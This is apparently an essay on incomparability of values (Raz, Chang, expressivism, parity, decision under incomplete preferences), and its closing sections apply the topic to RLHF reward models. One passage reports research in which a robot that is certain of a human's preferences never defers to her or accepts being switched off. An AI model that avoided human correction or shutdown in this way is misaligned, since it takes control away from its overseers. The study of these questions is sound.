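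### Friendship and money

Suppose someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would refuse, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks that social conventions determine what marriage and friendship are, and that these responses are part of such relationships. People do give up companionship for money indirectly, for example by taking a better-paid job far away, and nobody is indignant about that. Raz thinks this is because taking cash for not seeing someone symbolises a lack of loyalty, while moving for work does not.

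Raz also thinks the refusal depends on a belief about how companionship and money compare. Chang reconstructs his reasoning as an argument by elimination, with friendship as the example. If I believed friendship was worse than money, or equally good, my refusal could hardly show a high regard for friendship. If I believed it was better, I should be willing to buy a friend. Chang's example is that $99.99 would be a low price for her friendship with Eve. The only belief left is that the two are incomparable, and Raz concludes that only people who believe this can have friends.

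He does not think that someone who puts money above friends is mistaken, provided she knows that this view disqualifies her from friendship. So friendship and money may be incomparable for one person and comparable for another. No neutral point of view exists from which it is true or false that they can be compared. (Relativism about standards ties truth to the standards of whoever is judging, while Raz ties it to the practices a person takes part in.)

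Chang doubts that friendship requires believing that friends and money are incomparable. Someone who thinks a friendship is worth more than a dollar can surely still be a friend. And if someone has never considered the question, their answer to it could hardly show whether they have ever had friends.

Chang also points out that incomparability is symmetric. If friendship is incomparable with money, money is incomparable with friendship, so believing that they are incomparable can't express a higher regard for one of them. People can think law and music are incomparable without revering law. She suspects a confusion with the way critics call a pianist's performance "incomparable", meaning that it is far better than the others.

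The argument by elimination also has a gap, which Raz himself noticed. A person might rank avoiding any trade between friendship and money first, having friendship second and having money third. She would think friendship better than money but still refuse to sell a friend or buy one. Raz replied that such rankings fit people's choices but don't capture how they value things. If friendship were better, he thought, people who pursued money instead would be acting against reason, and most of us don't see them that way. Chang answers that sometimes we should. She thinks someone with the necessities of life but no friends or luxuries would be making a mistake to pursue luxuries when given an equal chance of making friends.

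Chang thinks that even if all of Raz's premises were correct, they would establish only "a mere shadow" of incomparability, because it would depend on which social conventions a person had joined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how serious this objection is. A claim can depend on convention and still be true. Marriage, for example, is partly conventional, and there are truths about what spouses owe each other. But a convention that friends don't sell each other makes it true only that selling a friend is a betrayal. It is much less clear how that convention could make "friendship is better than money" false.

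Chang proposes that a friendship can be *emphatically better* than a sum of money, meaning that it is better than that sum and would still be better however much money we added. This explains why someone would refuse to trade the friendship at any price, and it makes the judgement that the friendship is better true. The proposal applies to particular friendships, not to friendship in general. Chang imagines a strained but genuine friendship with the local butcher, and doesn't think it better than a million dollars' worth of cars, cruises and fine meals.

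### Expressing and describing

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* defines expressivism as the view that ethical claims express non-cognitive states of mind, and that these states make up the claims' meanings. Non-cognitive states, such as preferences and plans, are not beliefs about how things are. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, stresses that expressing a state is different from reporting it. When Cleo says "Anthony ought to give battle", she expresses a plan without saying that she has one, just as someone who says "It's raining" expresses a belief without mentioning it.

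Early expressivists denied that value judgements can be true or false. Their view avoids having to say what kind of fact would make law the better career and how anyone could discover it. Wright says that questions like these originally drove expressivists away from truth conditions. Expressivism also explains why people who call a career better tend to choose it, since a preference is already a motive. And it allows for disagreement without facts. In an example from Charles Stevenson, one friend says "Let's go to the cinema" and another says "No, let's go to the symphony". They disagree about what to do, though neither has said anything true or false.

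Most expressivists now allow that value judgements can be true. Wright calls this "the norm", and mentions later work by Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard. They can allow it because of minimalism about truth, on which calling "law is better than music" true says no more than that law is better than music. Anyone prepared to say that law is better than music can therefore also call the sentence true, whatever state of mind she is expressing. Dreier says that an expressivist asked for the truth conditions of a normative sentence can just repeat the sentence. But Wright warns that once expressivists accept such truths, they face the old questions about what these truths are and how we know them.

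Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith argue in *Minimalism and truth aptness* that a sentence must meet more than minimal standards to be truth-apt, meaning capable of being true or false. If they are right, value judgements may not be truth-apt. If a truth-apt sentence has to be one that somebody could believe, then "law is better" is truth-apt only if it expresses a belief, and expressivists have usually denied that it does.

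Minimal truth also makes it harder to say that a comparison is neither true nor false. Suppose that "law is better" is true if and only if law is better, and false if and only if law is not better. Then calling the sentence neither true nor false means saying both that law is not better and that it is not the case that law is not better, which is a contradiction. An expressivist who accepts this notion of truth can more easily call hard comparisons false, since that only means that law is not better, and likewise for the other comparisons. But she still has to say what attitude "law is not better" expresses.

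### The negation problem

Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, sets out a difficulty for that task, which Nicholas Unwin had raised about moral judgements. "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong" can be negated in three places: Jon does not think that murdering is wrong, Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong, or Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong. But if thinking something wrong is disapproving of it, there are only two places: Jon does not disapprove of murdering, or Jon disapproves of not murdering. Neither corresponds to thinking that murdering is not wrong.

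The same problem arises for comparisons if thinking one career better is preferring it.

| What Jon thinks | Jon's attitude |
| --- | --- |
| Jon thinks that law is better than music | he prefers law to music |
| Jon does not think that law is better than music | he does not prefer law to music |
| Jon thinks that law is not better than music | ? |
| Jon thinks that music is better than law | he prefers music to law |

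To call the careers incommensurable is to deny all three standard comparisons, so each denial needs the kind of state that is missing from the table. A lack of preference isn't enough, because a person who has never heard of either career also has no preference between them.

For moral judgements, the obvious solution is to add a second attitude, which Schroeder calls tolerance. "Murdering is not wrong" would then express tolerance of murdering. But expressivists still need to explain why disapproving of murdering is inconsistent with tolerating it. Believing that grass is green is inconsistent with believing that it is not green because the beliefs' contents conflict. Schroeder calls this A-type inconsistency. Disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes with the same content, and he calls a conflict between them B-type inconsistency. He thinks expressivists who take this conflict for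 granted are assuming what they need to explain.

Disapproval alone is not enough either. Suppose that "stealing is not wrong" expressed disapproval of x, where x rules out stealing, and that "not stealing is not wrong" expressed disapproval of y, where y rules out not stealing. Then x and y would rule each other out, so disapproving of both would be inconsistent. But one can consistently think that neither stealing nor not stealing is wrong.

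Schroeder thinks the problem can be solved, but not by relying on unexplained B-type inconsistency. Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, accept a basic conflict of this type, between assent and dissent. They argue that this is no less explanatory than relying on A-type inconsistency, which also requires a stipulation. Applied to the careers, their idea distinguishes a believer in incommensurability, who dissents from all three standard comparisons, from someone who hasn't made up her mind, who neither assents nor dissents. But we can't infer from assent and dissent alone how either person is disposed to choose, and the connection with choice was one of expressivism's attractions.

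### Indifferent or undecided?

Gibbard represents normative states of mind by *hyperplans*, which are complete plans for every situation a person could conceivably face. Nobody has one, so Gibbard represents a real person's state of mind by the set of all the hyperplans she hasn't ruled out, and the set shrinks as she makes up her mind. If you are undecided between law and music, some of your remaining hyperplans require law and others require music. If you are indifferent, they all permit either.

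Schroeder objects that Gibbard's hyperplans never leave two options open in this way. Silk (2015), in *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, thinks this misreads Gibbard, who allows options to tie for best. Either way, expressivists must explain what makes a person indifferent rather than undecided. They can't say that she believes the careers are equally good, because that belief is what they are trying to explain.

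In 2006 Dreier defined being indifferent and being undecided using only preferences. You are indifferent between two options if you prefer neither and they compare in the same way with every third option. You are undecided if you prefer neither but some third option compares differently with them. For example, suppose you prefer eleven jellybeans to ten but have no preference between either amount and a doughnut. By Dreier's definition, you are undecided between the ten jellybeans and the doughnut.

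Raz's chooser has the same pattern of preferences, so she counts as undecided under the definition, even if she has thought the matter through and concluded that the careers are incommensurable. Silk makes this objection using the example of a parent who can save only one of two children. The parent prefers neither, and a free box of tissues for saving one of them wouldn't settle the choice. Yet the parent may have considered the question fully, and further reflection might not change the parent's mind. Silk calls this attitude "decidedly treating as incomparable".

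Dreier's definition can also count undecided people as indifferent. Silk imagines Chip, who would rather eat vanilla or chocolate ice cream than be stabbed, and would rather win the lottery than eat either. Chip has never compared the two flavours and has no other preferences, so no third option distinguishes them. Dreier thought such cases would be rare, because most people have many preferences, including preferences between gambles. Silk replies that asking Chip to choose between gambles might lead him to form a new preference.

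Silk's own account starts with *weak preference*, or preferring one option at least as much as another. He develops the account mainly for "have to", but we can extend it to "better". Someone who thinks law is better weakly prefers law to music, but not music to law. If she thinks they are equally good, she weakly prefers each to the other. If she treats them as incomparable, she weakly prefers neither.

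Silk represents a person's indecision by the several orderings the person has left open, such as one with law on top, one with music on top and one with a tie. The person thinks that law is *not* better only if none of the open orderings ranks law above music. This fills the blank in Jon's table and explains why "law is better" and "law is not better" are inconsistent, because no single ordering can satisfy both.

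According to Silk, these states also show in people's choices. An indifferent person treats the two options alike whatever else is available. Someone who treats law and music as incomparable may choose either when they are the only options. If an improved law career is also available, she might still choose music, but she would never choose the original law career. An undecided person puts off choosing.

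The last test is the least reliable. Someone who is sure the careers are incommensurable may also put off a decision that will shape her life, and an undecided person may choose when an offer is about to expire. These exceptions don't refute Silk, because he treats choices as evidence of an attitude, not as the attitude itself. But he needs to say more about how the two states of mind differ.

Expressivists can't avoid the problem by denying that any options are incomparable, because people can still think that some are, as Silk points out. Chang's opponents think so, though she denies it, and an expressivist should be able to say what they are thinking.

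### Would permission be enough?

Parity requires yet another state of mind. Silk sets aside any difference between parity and incomparability, and such a difference is hard to find in a person's preferences between careers. Someone who thinks two careers are on a par and someone who thinks they are incomparable may both have the same preferences as Raz's chooser.

An expressivist could, as Gert allowed, borrow the fitting-attitudes definition and say that a person who calls two careers on a par permits preferring either. Different judgements would then correspond to different attitudes towards preferences.

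| What a person says | Her attitude towards preferences |
| --- | --- |
| "Law is better" | she requires a preference for law |
| "They are equally good" | she requires indifference |
| "They are on a par" | she permits preferring law and permits preferring music |
| "They are incomparable" (in Rabinowicz's sense) | she permits neither preference, nor indifference |
| "I have not decided" | she has not settled what to require or permit |

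Unlike the view that thinking law better is simply preferring it, this lets someone prefer law while calling the careers on a par.

But permission is a form of tolerance, so we need to explain why permitting a preference for music conflicts with requiring a preference for law. Silk defines the two attitudes this way: a person requires something when it happens in all of the alternatives they most prefer, and permits it when it happens in some of them. We can apply these definitions to alternatives that differ in what people prefer. On this account, the judgement that two careers are on a par is a preference about preferences. Permitting and requiring then conflict because no ordering can have people preferring law to music in all of the top alternatives and music to law in some of them.

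But people permit preferences for many reasons. A teacher may think law is the better career for a pupil and still permit him to prefer music, because she believes that pupils should make up their own minds. She doesn't think the careers are on a par. The fitting-attitudes analysis excludes her reason because it doesn't come from the careers themselves. Expressivists need to build the same restriction into the attitude of permitting. If they do this by adding a belief about which reasons are good, they must explain that belief as an attitude too.

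Permission also doesn't distinguish parity from incomparability in Chang's sense, since people who believe in parity and people who believe in incomparability can both accept that choosing either option is permitted. An expressivist might conclude that the two sides have the same attitude and disagree only about a word. Chang would reply that they have different attitudes to choosing, since she thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable.

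## What may one choose when no option is better?

Even if all three standard comparisons between law and music are false, nothing follows yet about whether a person may become a lawyer. We also need a principle that connects comparisons with choices, and philosophers have proposed two main ones:

- *Optimisation*: an option is a justified choice if and only if it is at least as good as every alternative.
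- *Maximisation*: an option is a justified choice if and only if no alternative is better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the second principle to Sen. The two principles permit the same choices whenever every pair of options has a ranking, because an option that no alternative beats is then at least as good as all of them. They differ if law and music are incommensurable.

| Careers on offer | Optimisation permits | Maximisation permits |
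| --- | --- | --- |
| law, improved law | improved law | improved law |
| law, music | neither | either |
| law, music, improved law | none | music or improved law |

An optimiser can accept that someone offered only law and music will have to choose without the support of reason. Maximisation permits more choices, but it still rules out the original law career once the improved one is available. Those who agree with Slote that "good enough" can suffice reject both principles, and might permit the original law career even then.

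### Choosing, picking and plumping

Chang's view, *comparativism*, is close to optimisation. It too requires a positive comparison to justify a choice, but it counts parity as one.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang matches each relation between options with a response. If one option is better, a rational agent chooses it. If they are equally good, she *picks* one arbitrarily, because her reasons leave the matter open. If they are incomparable, she can only *plump* for one. Plumping is arbitrary too, but Chang thinks it is not an exercise of reason at all. Chang models it on Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. Sartre thinks the young man has no reasons or values to guide him until he chooses.

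People who choose between careers seem to respond to reasons, and Chang infers that their options are comparable. This inference won't persuade anyone who thinks, as Raz does, that reasons can justify a choice between incomparable options. On his view, someone choosing between law and music has good reasons for each, and these are enough to justify either choice.

Raz also gives a role to what a person wants. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, and you want the pear. In his view, your wanting it does not count when you compare the two, but makes it rational to choose the pear once the comparison has failed. Chang objects that if the want mattered from the start, Raz is counting it twice, and that if it didn't, he has replaced the original choice with a different one, in which the pear is better.

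That is a good objection to using a want as a tie-breaker, but Raz doesn't need a tie-breaker to show that a person may choose either career. He needs only the claim that people may act on a good reason when nothing defeats it. Chang replies that "not worse" can mean either that the comparison has a conclusion, for example that the options are equal or on a par, or only that there was no conclusion to reach. She thinks that in the second sense it can't justify a choice.

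She is right that the absence of a ranking alone justifies nothing. The number four is not worse than the colour blue in taste, but that gives nobody a reason to choose it, because it has nothing in its favour as food. A career in law, however, has a great deal in its favour. Someone who has considered everything and found the reasons for law undefeated seems justified in choosing it, whether or not any further comparison is true.

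### Reasons that a person creates

If law and music are on a par, comparativism permits either, but it seems wrong to settle on a career by tossing a coin. Chang responds that people can create reasons. She distinguishes *given reasons*, which come from facts outside a person's will, from *will-based reasons*, which come from the will itself. When given reasons are on a par, a person can commit herself to some feature of an option, such as the security of a legal career. Her commitment makes that feature a new reason for her to choose law, and she may then have most reason to choose it. Another person could commit to the fulfilment of a musical career and have most reason to become a musician.

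Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind does not need anyone else to accept it. It is also optional. A person may instead *drift* into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents, without committing herself to anything it offers. Chang remarks that law schools are full of drifters, and she considers drifting rational too.

Security now seems to count twice, once when the person compares the careers and again when she commits. Chang objected to the same double counting in Raz's treatment of the pear. She answers that reasons differ by source as well as by content, so one fact can supply both a given reason and a will-based one. A follower of Raz might say something similar about wants. The important difference is that Chang's new reason comes from something the person does, whereas a person may simply find that she wants a pear.

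Chang holds that commitments can add reasons only where the given reasons do not settle the choice, since otherwise people could give themselves reasons to maim and murder. The given reasons for law and music remain on a par after someone commits to law. So that person can have most reason to become a lawyer even though "law is better than music" is still false when judged by the given reasons alone.

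### Two permissible swaps and a loss

Suppose someone has the improved legal career. Neither it nor music is better, so maximisation permits her to swap it for music. It also permits her to swap music for the original legal career later. Together, these two permissible swaps leave her 0.4 worse off at every admissible weight. If she then pays a small fee to get the improved legal career back, she is back where she started with less money, and she could repeat the cycle. Chang's view permits the same swaps if the careers are on a par.

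Which swap was a loss depends on the account of truth. If the comparisons are all false, neither swap was a change for the worse, although the two together were. On the vagueness view, at least one swap was a loss. At weights above 0.45, improved law is better than music, so the first swap was a loss. At 0.45 and below, music is better than law, so the second swap was a loss. It is therefore true that she made a bad swap, but not true of either swap that it was the bad one. If she is merely ignorant of the correct weight, one particular swap was certainly bad, but she doesn't know which.

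In a reply reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nien-hê Hsieh argues that the reasons for having a career are also reasons not to keep switching. A career succeeds only through continued engagement, and someone who keeps switching has in effect chosen neither career. Succeeding in a career other than law may also require a person to value what that career offers, so that the attractions of law no longer apply to her as they once did. This argument is convincing for careers but less so for desserts, which don't require continued engagement.

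Broome agrees that a decision can sometimes create value, but he doubts that it always does. He suggests instead that choosing between two options also settles other choices. A person who chooses music over an improved legal career has also chosen it over any worse legal career, so she should refuse to swap music for one later. She may change her mind, provided she repudiates her first choice. Broome finds it puzzling when someone endorses both decisions at the same time, though he doesn't think it irrational in itself to end up worse off than one might have been.

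His reply identifies something odd about her without changing the value of the careers. It also makes what she may choose depend on her history. Law is no worse than music, yet she may not take it unless she disowns an earlier decision. Broome acknowledges that someone who sincerely changes her mind at every step can still go round the circle.

Chang can say that a person who has committed to music has most reason to keep it. But she denies that commitments bind people in the future. A person can commit to building a life with someone and undo the commitment a moment later if she can no longer put herself behind it. Chang contrasts this with *resolute choice*, a binding decision to follow a plan, which lets rational agents avoid such losses. So a commitment to music prevents the second swap only while it lasts, and a drifter has no commitment to prevent it.

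### Caspar Hare's gambles

A single choice can raise a similar problem if it involves chance. In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a pair of gambles that we can illustrate with careers. Suppose an improved music career scores 0.4 more than a music career for both security and fulfilment. A fair coin toss determines which career a person gets.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gamble | law | music |
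| Sweetened gamble | improved music | improved law |

The sweetened gamble is sure to yield an improved career. But if the coin lands heads, it yields improved music while the plain gamble yields law, and if the coin lands tails, it yields improved law while the plain gamble yields music. In both cases, neither career is better than the other.

Hare concluded that one should "take the sugar". Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend this verdict with the principle of Stochastic Dominance. It requires you to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first gives at least as great a chance of something you like at least as much as that outcome, and for some outcome a greater chance. The sweetened gamble meets this condition because it gives the same even chances of law and music as the plain one, with each career improved,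 and it shouldn't matter which side of the coin leads to which career.

The opposing principle is Statewise Maximality, on which you may lack a preference for the sweetened gamble if, whichever way the coin lands, you may lack a preference for what the gamble yields. One argument for it, which appeals to deference, is that you know you would not prefer the sweetened gamble if you could see the coin, so you need not prefer it now.

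Francis and Gustafsson reply that people shouldn't always defer to their better-informed selves. Suppose one gamble gives improved law on heads and law on tails, and another gives the reverse. You would certainly prefer one of them once you saw the coin, but you should be indifferent beforehand. Defenders of deference must therefore explain why people should defer to their better-informed selves' lack of preference but not to their lack of indifference.

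A second argument is that gambles matter only for the outcomes they lead to, and taking the sweetened gamble will not lead to a better outcome than taking the plain one. Francis and Gustafsson consider a strict version of this idea, which treats a state as neutral when neither outcome is preferred there. They show that it produces cycles. Take three gambles with three equally likely states, and list what each yields in order:

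- First gamble: improved law, music, law.
- Second gamble: law, improved law, music.
- Third gamble: music, law, improved law.

In the first state, the first gamble's outcome is preferred to the second's, and in the other two states neither outcome is preferred, so the first gamble is preferred overall. By the same reasoning, the second gamble is preferred to the third, and the third to the first.

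They propose looking instead at what makes the outcomes attractive. In the career model, the plain gamble is ahead on security by 3.6 if the coin lands heads, but the sweetened gamble is ahead by 4.4 if it lands tails. On fulfilment, the sweetened gamble is ahead by 4.4 on heads and behind by 3.6 on tails. Both considerations therefore favour the sweetened gamble overall. I find no comparable consideration on the other side, only that these advantages do not add up to a better career on either heads or tails. Philosophers still disagree about the case, and Miriam Schoenfield is among those who argue that one may choose the plain gamble.

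### A gamble whose prizes nobody prefers

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents a harder case. Mira likes marbles and matchsticks, and has no preference between keeping what she owns and trading two of either for four of the other. Someone offers her a coin flip. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks.

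On average the game yields one extra marble and one extra matchstick. Mira would prefer that gain to what she has, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk, so it seems she should prefer the game. But she doesn't prefer either of its prizes to what she has, and Lederman thinks a preference for the game would therefore be inexplicable. He rules it out with a principle he calls *Negative Dominance*, which says that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. Hare's sweetened gamble meets this condition because improved law is better than law, although the two never come up on the same side of the coin.

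Lederman shows that the principle conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory, given modest assumptions about how Mira values each good. According to Independence, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same chance of some third gamble, and vice versa. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), he keeps incomplete preferences, gives up Independence, and proves that the resulting theory is consistent.

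Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. In their example, a job pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values each extra dollar equally, and each extra day off equally, would presumably prefer the first offer, even if she didn't prefer it to either of the other packages taken alone. Her preference can be explained by the first offer having more pay and more holiday than the gamble does on average, though Lederman would answer that nobody ever receives the average.

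### Two people and one coin

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue that all options can be ranked. They call two lives incomparable when neither is at least as good as the other, so the argument also counts against parity. In their case, the careers of two people, Ann and Ben, depend on one coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First lottery | Ann: law; Ben: music | Ann: music; Ben: law |
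| Second lottery | Ann: improved law; Ben: law | Ann: music; Ben: music |

1. Suppose that law and music are incommensurable for each person. Then no possible outcome of the second lottery is better than any possible outcome of the first, if the improvement is small enough.
2. By Negative Dominance, the second lottery is not better.
3. Ben has an even chance of law or music in both lotteries. Ann has the same chances in both, except that the second improves her legal career.
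4. The second lottery is therefore better for Ann and no worse for Ben. By a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call *Personal Good*, it is better overall, which contradicts step 2.

If both principles are true, law and music can't be incommensurable. A later version, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, relies on the same two principles. The argument is ingenious, but it draws a conclusion about careers from claims about lotteries. Tarsney and colleagues admit that this order may seem backwards, since how two lives compare looks like the more basic question. They also show that the principles conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even when all the outcomes can be ranked, so at least one principle probably has exceptions.

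Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good, because it ignores how equally things turn out. Tarsney and colleagues think that believers in incommensurability would do better to reject Negative Dominance, and the career model supports them. If we simply add Ann's and Ben's totals, the outcomes compare like this:

| Weight on security | One in law, one in music | One in improved law, one in law | Both in music |
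| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| 0.6 | 13.2 | 14.4 | 12.4 |

At each weight, one of the second lottery's two outcomes beats the mixed outcome, but neither does so at every weight. The second lottery's average is always 0.2 higher. Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle, which this case satisfies: a lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, one of its outcomes beats one of the other's.

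The weaker principle suits the vagueness view especially well, because on that view it is true that some outcome of the second lottery is better, though not true of any particular one. Someone who thinks that all the weights are correct can adopt the principle too, but she has to say that one lottery can be better than another even though none of its outcomes is better than any of the other's. The example of the job offers makes that easier to accept.

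### Permission on the other accounts

If the comparisons are neither true nor false, so are claims about which option a person may choose. Law and music have a ranking at each weight, so optimisation and maximisation agree. Both permit law at 0.5 and above, and music at 0.5 and below. "She may become a lawyer" and "She may become a musician" are therefore each neither true nor false, though it is true that she may become at least one of the two. A defender of vagueness needs a further principle to conclude that she may choose either, namely that people may settle indeterminate questions as they like.

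The fitting-attitudes analysis defines parity in terms of permission, so two careers are on a par when people may prefer either. But even if a person may prefer either career on one occasion, that doesn't settle whether she may reverse her preference next year, or what she should think of Hare's gambles. Expressivism offers even less guidance, since it holds that calling a choice permissible expresses one more attitude.

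If every comparison is true or false but nobody knows which, one career is the better choice unless the two tie, and the person has to act without knowing. Suppose she spreads her confidence evenly over the weights from 0.4 to 0.6. Law and music then both have an expected total of 6.5, and improved law has 6.9. If she goes by expected totals, she should choose improved law over music, so a small improvement settles the choice. But it doesn't settle the choice for Raz's chooser. Those who attribute her hesitation to ignorance must either call it a mistake or find another rule for acting when unsure how much security counts.

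## What does a value function learned from choices record?

Raz's chooser can put off deciding between law and music, but people who judge an AI system's answers usually have to pick one. Developers show a judge two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a rule that gives every possible answer a number, and then train the system to produce answers with higher numbers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model gives every answer a number, it ranks even answers that judges find as hard to rank as law and music.

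### One number for each option

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, describe the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies reward modelling in RLHF. If r(x) is the reward of option x, then:

P(judge chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

The model treats the probability that a judge chooses one option over another as the logistic function of the first option's reward minus the second's. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the judges' actual choices most probable.

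A reward model gives each option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. The model therefore satisfies completeness whatever the judges thought, and it even ranks pairs that nobody has compared. The formula allows for uncertainty about what a judge will choose, but it cannot represent two options as unranked.

Suppose judges compare the three careers, with equally many comparisons of each pair. They split 50-50 on law and music, and also on improved law and music, but they choose improved law over law 95% of the time. To reproduce both even splits, the model would have to give law and music the same reward, and music and improved law the same reward. Law and improved law would then have the same reward too, which conflicts with the 95%. (The small-improvement argument uses the same reasoning to show that law and music aren't equally good.)

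The best fit is a compromise that makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Improved law won 95% of its comparisons with law and 50% of those with music, for a total of 1.45. By symmetry, music's reward is halfway between the rewards of the two legal careers. If d is the gap between those two rewards, the logistic function of d plus the logistic function of d/2 must equal 1.45, so d is about 1.33.

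| Comparison | Judges' choices | Fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improved law over law | 95% | 79% |
| Improved law over music | 50% | 66% |
| Music over law | 50% | 66% |

The fitted model ranks improved law above music and music above law, but neither preference is in the data. In the career model, that ranking is correct only for weights on security between 0.45 and 0.5, a quarter of the admissible range. A million more choices in the same proportions would give the same fit. An AI system that always picked the highest-reward option would choose improved law over music every time, although the judges were evenly split.

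Engineers could find the problem by comparing the predictions with the splits. But if each pair is compared only once, there is no split to check.

If "improved law is better than music" is false, the reward model has ranked the careers wrongly. On the vagueness view, the model gives a definite ranking where the meaning of "better" doesn't determine one. If the sentence is true but nobody knows it, the ranking is correct, but the judges' even split is not evidence for it.

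### What an even split can mean

Judges might split 50-50 between careers in law and music because they think the careers are equally good, because they don't know which is better, because they disagree, or because the careers are incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) likewise observes that choices alone can't distinguish the explanations of a hard choice. Two further tests can narrow down the explanations.

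| Reason for the split | Ask the same judge again | Replace law with improved law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The careers seem equally good | answers may change | most choose improved law |
| Judges disagree | each repeats the first answer | little change if they disagree strongly |
| Judges do not know | answers may change | little change |
| The careers are incomparable | answers may change | little change |

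The small improvement rules out equality, and asking again can reveal disagreement. The split after the improvement also depends on how widely the judges disagree. If their weights on security were spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the three quarters with weights above 0.45 would choose improved law over music. The split would stay near 50-50 only if the judges disagreed more widely or the improvement were smaller.

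Neither test separates ignorance from incomparability. Giving judges more information about the careers might help, but they couldn't learn from it how much security ought to count. So someone who thinks security has one correct weight and someone who thinks it has several can accept all the same data.

Chawla and colleagues use a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own rewards and its own share of the choices. Two models with equal shares can reproduce all three of the judges' splits if one gives music a much higher reward than both legal careers and the other gives it a much lower one. But the mixture doesn't explain the splits, because the two models could describe either two groups of judges or one person who sees the careers differently on different days.

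The same method gives some evidence about people. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided who should die when a runaway car had to hit one of two groups. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to these answers and found an effective number of 2.57 rankings, where 1 would mean that a single ranking had all the weight. The answers came from many people, so the result could reflect disagreement between them and doesn't show that any one person's preferences were incomplete.

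### When hesitation looks like error

Treating hesitation as error could affect whether an AI system accepts human supervision. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies this with an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. The robot can carry out its plan, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then approves the plan or switches the robot off.

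They first suppose that the human ranks everything by a single utility function. If she always chooses what is best by that function, the robot never does worse by deferring to her. But if she sometimes makes random errors and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring is never the best action, because it only gives her a chance to reject a good plan or approve a bad one. In simulations, a robot that didn't represent its own uncertainty never deferred.

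The human may instead have two utilities, such as security and fulfilment. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that when the two utilities rank her options differently, she combines them with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. If her weight on security averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she would choose law over music half the time, improved law over music about 69% of the time, and improved law over law every time.

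To the robot, she looks like someone with a single utility function who makes random errors, although she has made no mistake. The apparent errors are largest where her two utilities conflict. A robot certain of its estimate would therefore never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" because they usually force judges to choose.

That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The robot stops deferring only if it is also certain of her preferences. The varying weight is an assumption about how people choose, though Benavoli and colleagues say that other mechanisms have a similar effect. The argument does show that a record of forced choices can make a reasonable person look unreliable.

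### Letting judges decline to choose

Letting judges call two answers a tie doesn't change the fit if developers then count each tie as half a win for each side, because law and music still have a 50-50 split. The reward model needs some way to represent a tie.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the human choose both options when she can't rank them, and learning several utilities instead of one. One option then counts as better only if it is better by every utility. In a simulated example, they recovered the general shape of two hidden utilities from 100 choices among 60 options.

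They also prove that, with such answers, deferring to a rational human is never *dominated*, meaning that no other action is better by every utility. This doesn't show that the robot should defer. A plan that increases security and reduces fulfilment might not be dominated either, so a robot following maximisation could be permitted to carry it out without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that a robot in this position takes no action, but that conclusion requires a further rule.

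The answer "both" is also ambiguous, because a judge may give it when she has a single utility function but can't notice small differences. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this from true incomparability, and two small improvements in a row can help tell the two apart. Suppose she notices each improvement to the law career, but still answers "both" when comparing music with the original law career and with the twice-improved one. As Silk's coffee example showed, a single utility function with a fixed threshold for noticing differences can't produce that pattern.

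Another proposal is to tell judges which standard to use. A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, objects to training separate reward models for helpfulness and harmfulness and then combining their scores. It recommends asking judges which response would benefit humanity more. Judges would then all answer the same question, but some pairs would still be hard to compare, as law and music show.

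An AI system also has to use incomplete information correctly. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four language models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the ranking didn't settle the question, all four almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained 20. Their answers seldom identified this rule as an assumption.

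In a related task, Hosseini and colleagues let models answer "there is not enough information to decide". This option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise questions with no answer, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet tended to choose it even when there was enough information. Human judges might overuse such an option too, so developers would need to test it on pairs with a clear ranking.

### Is completeness worth learning?

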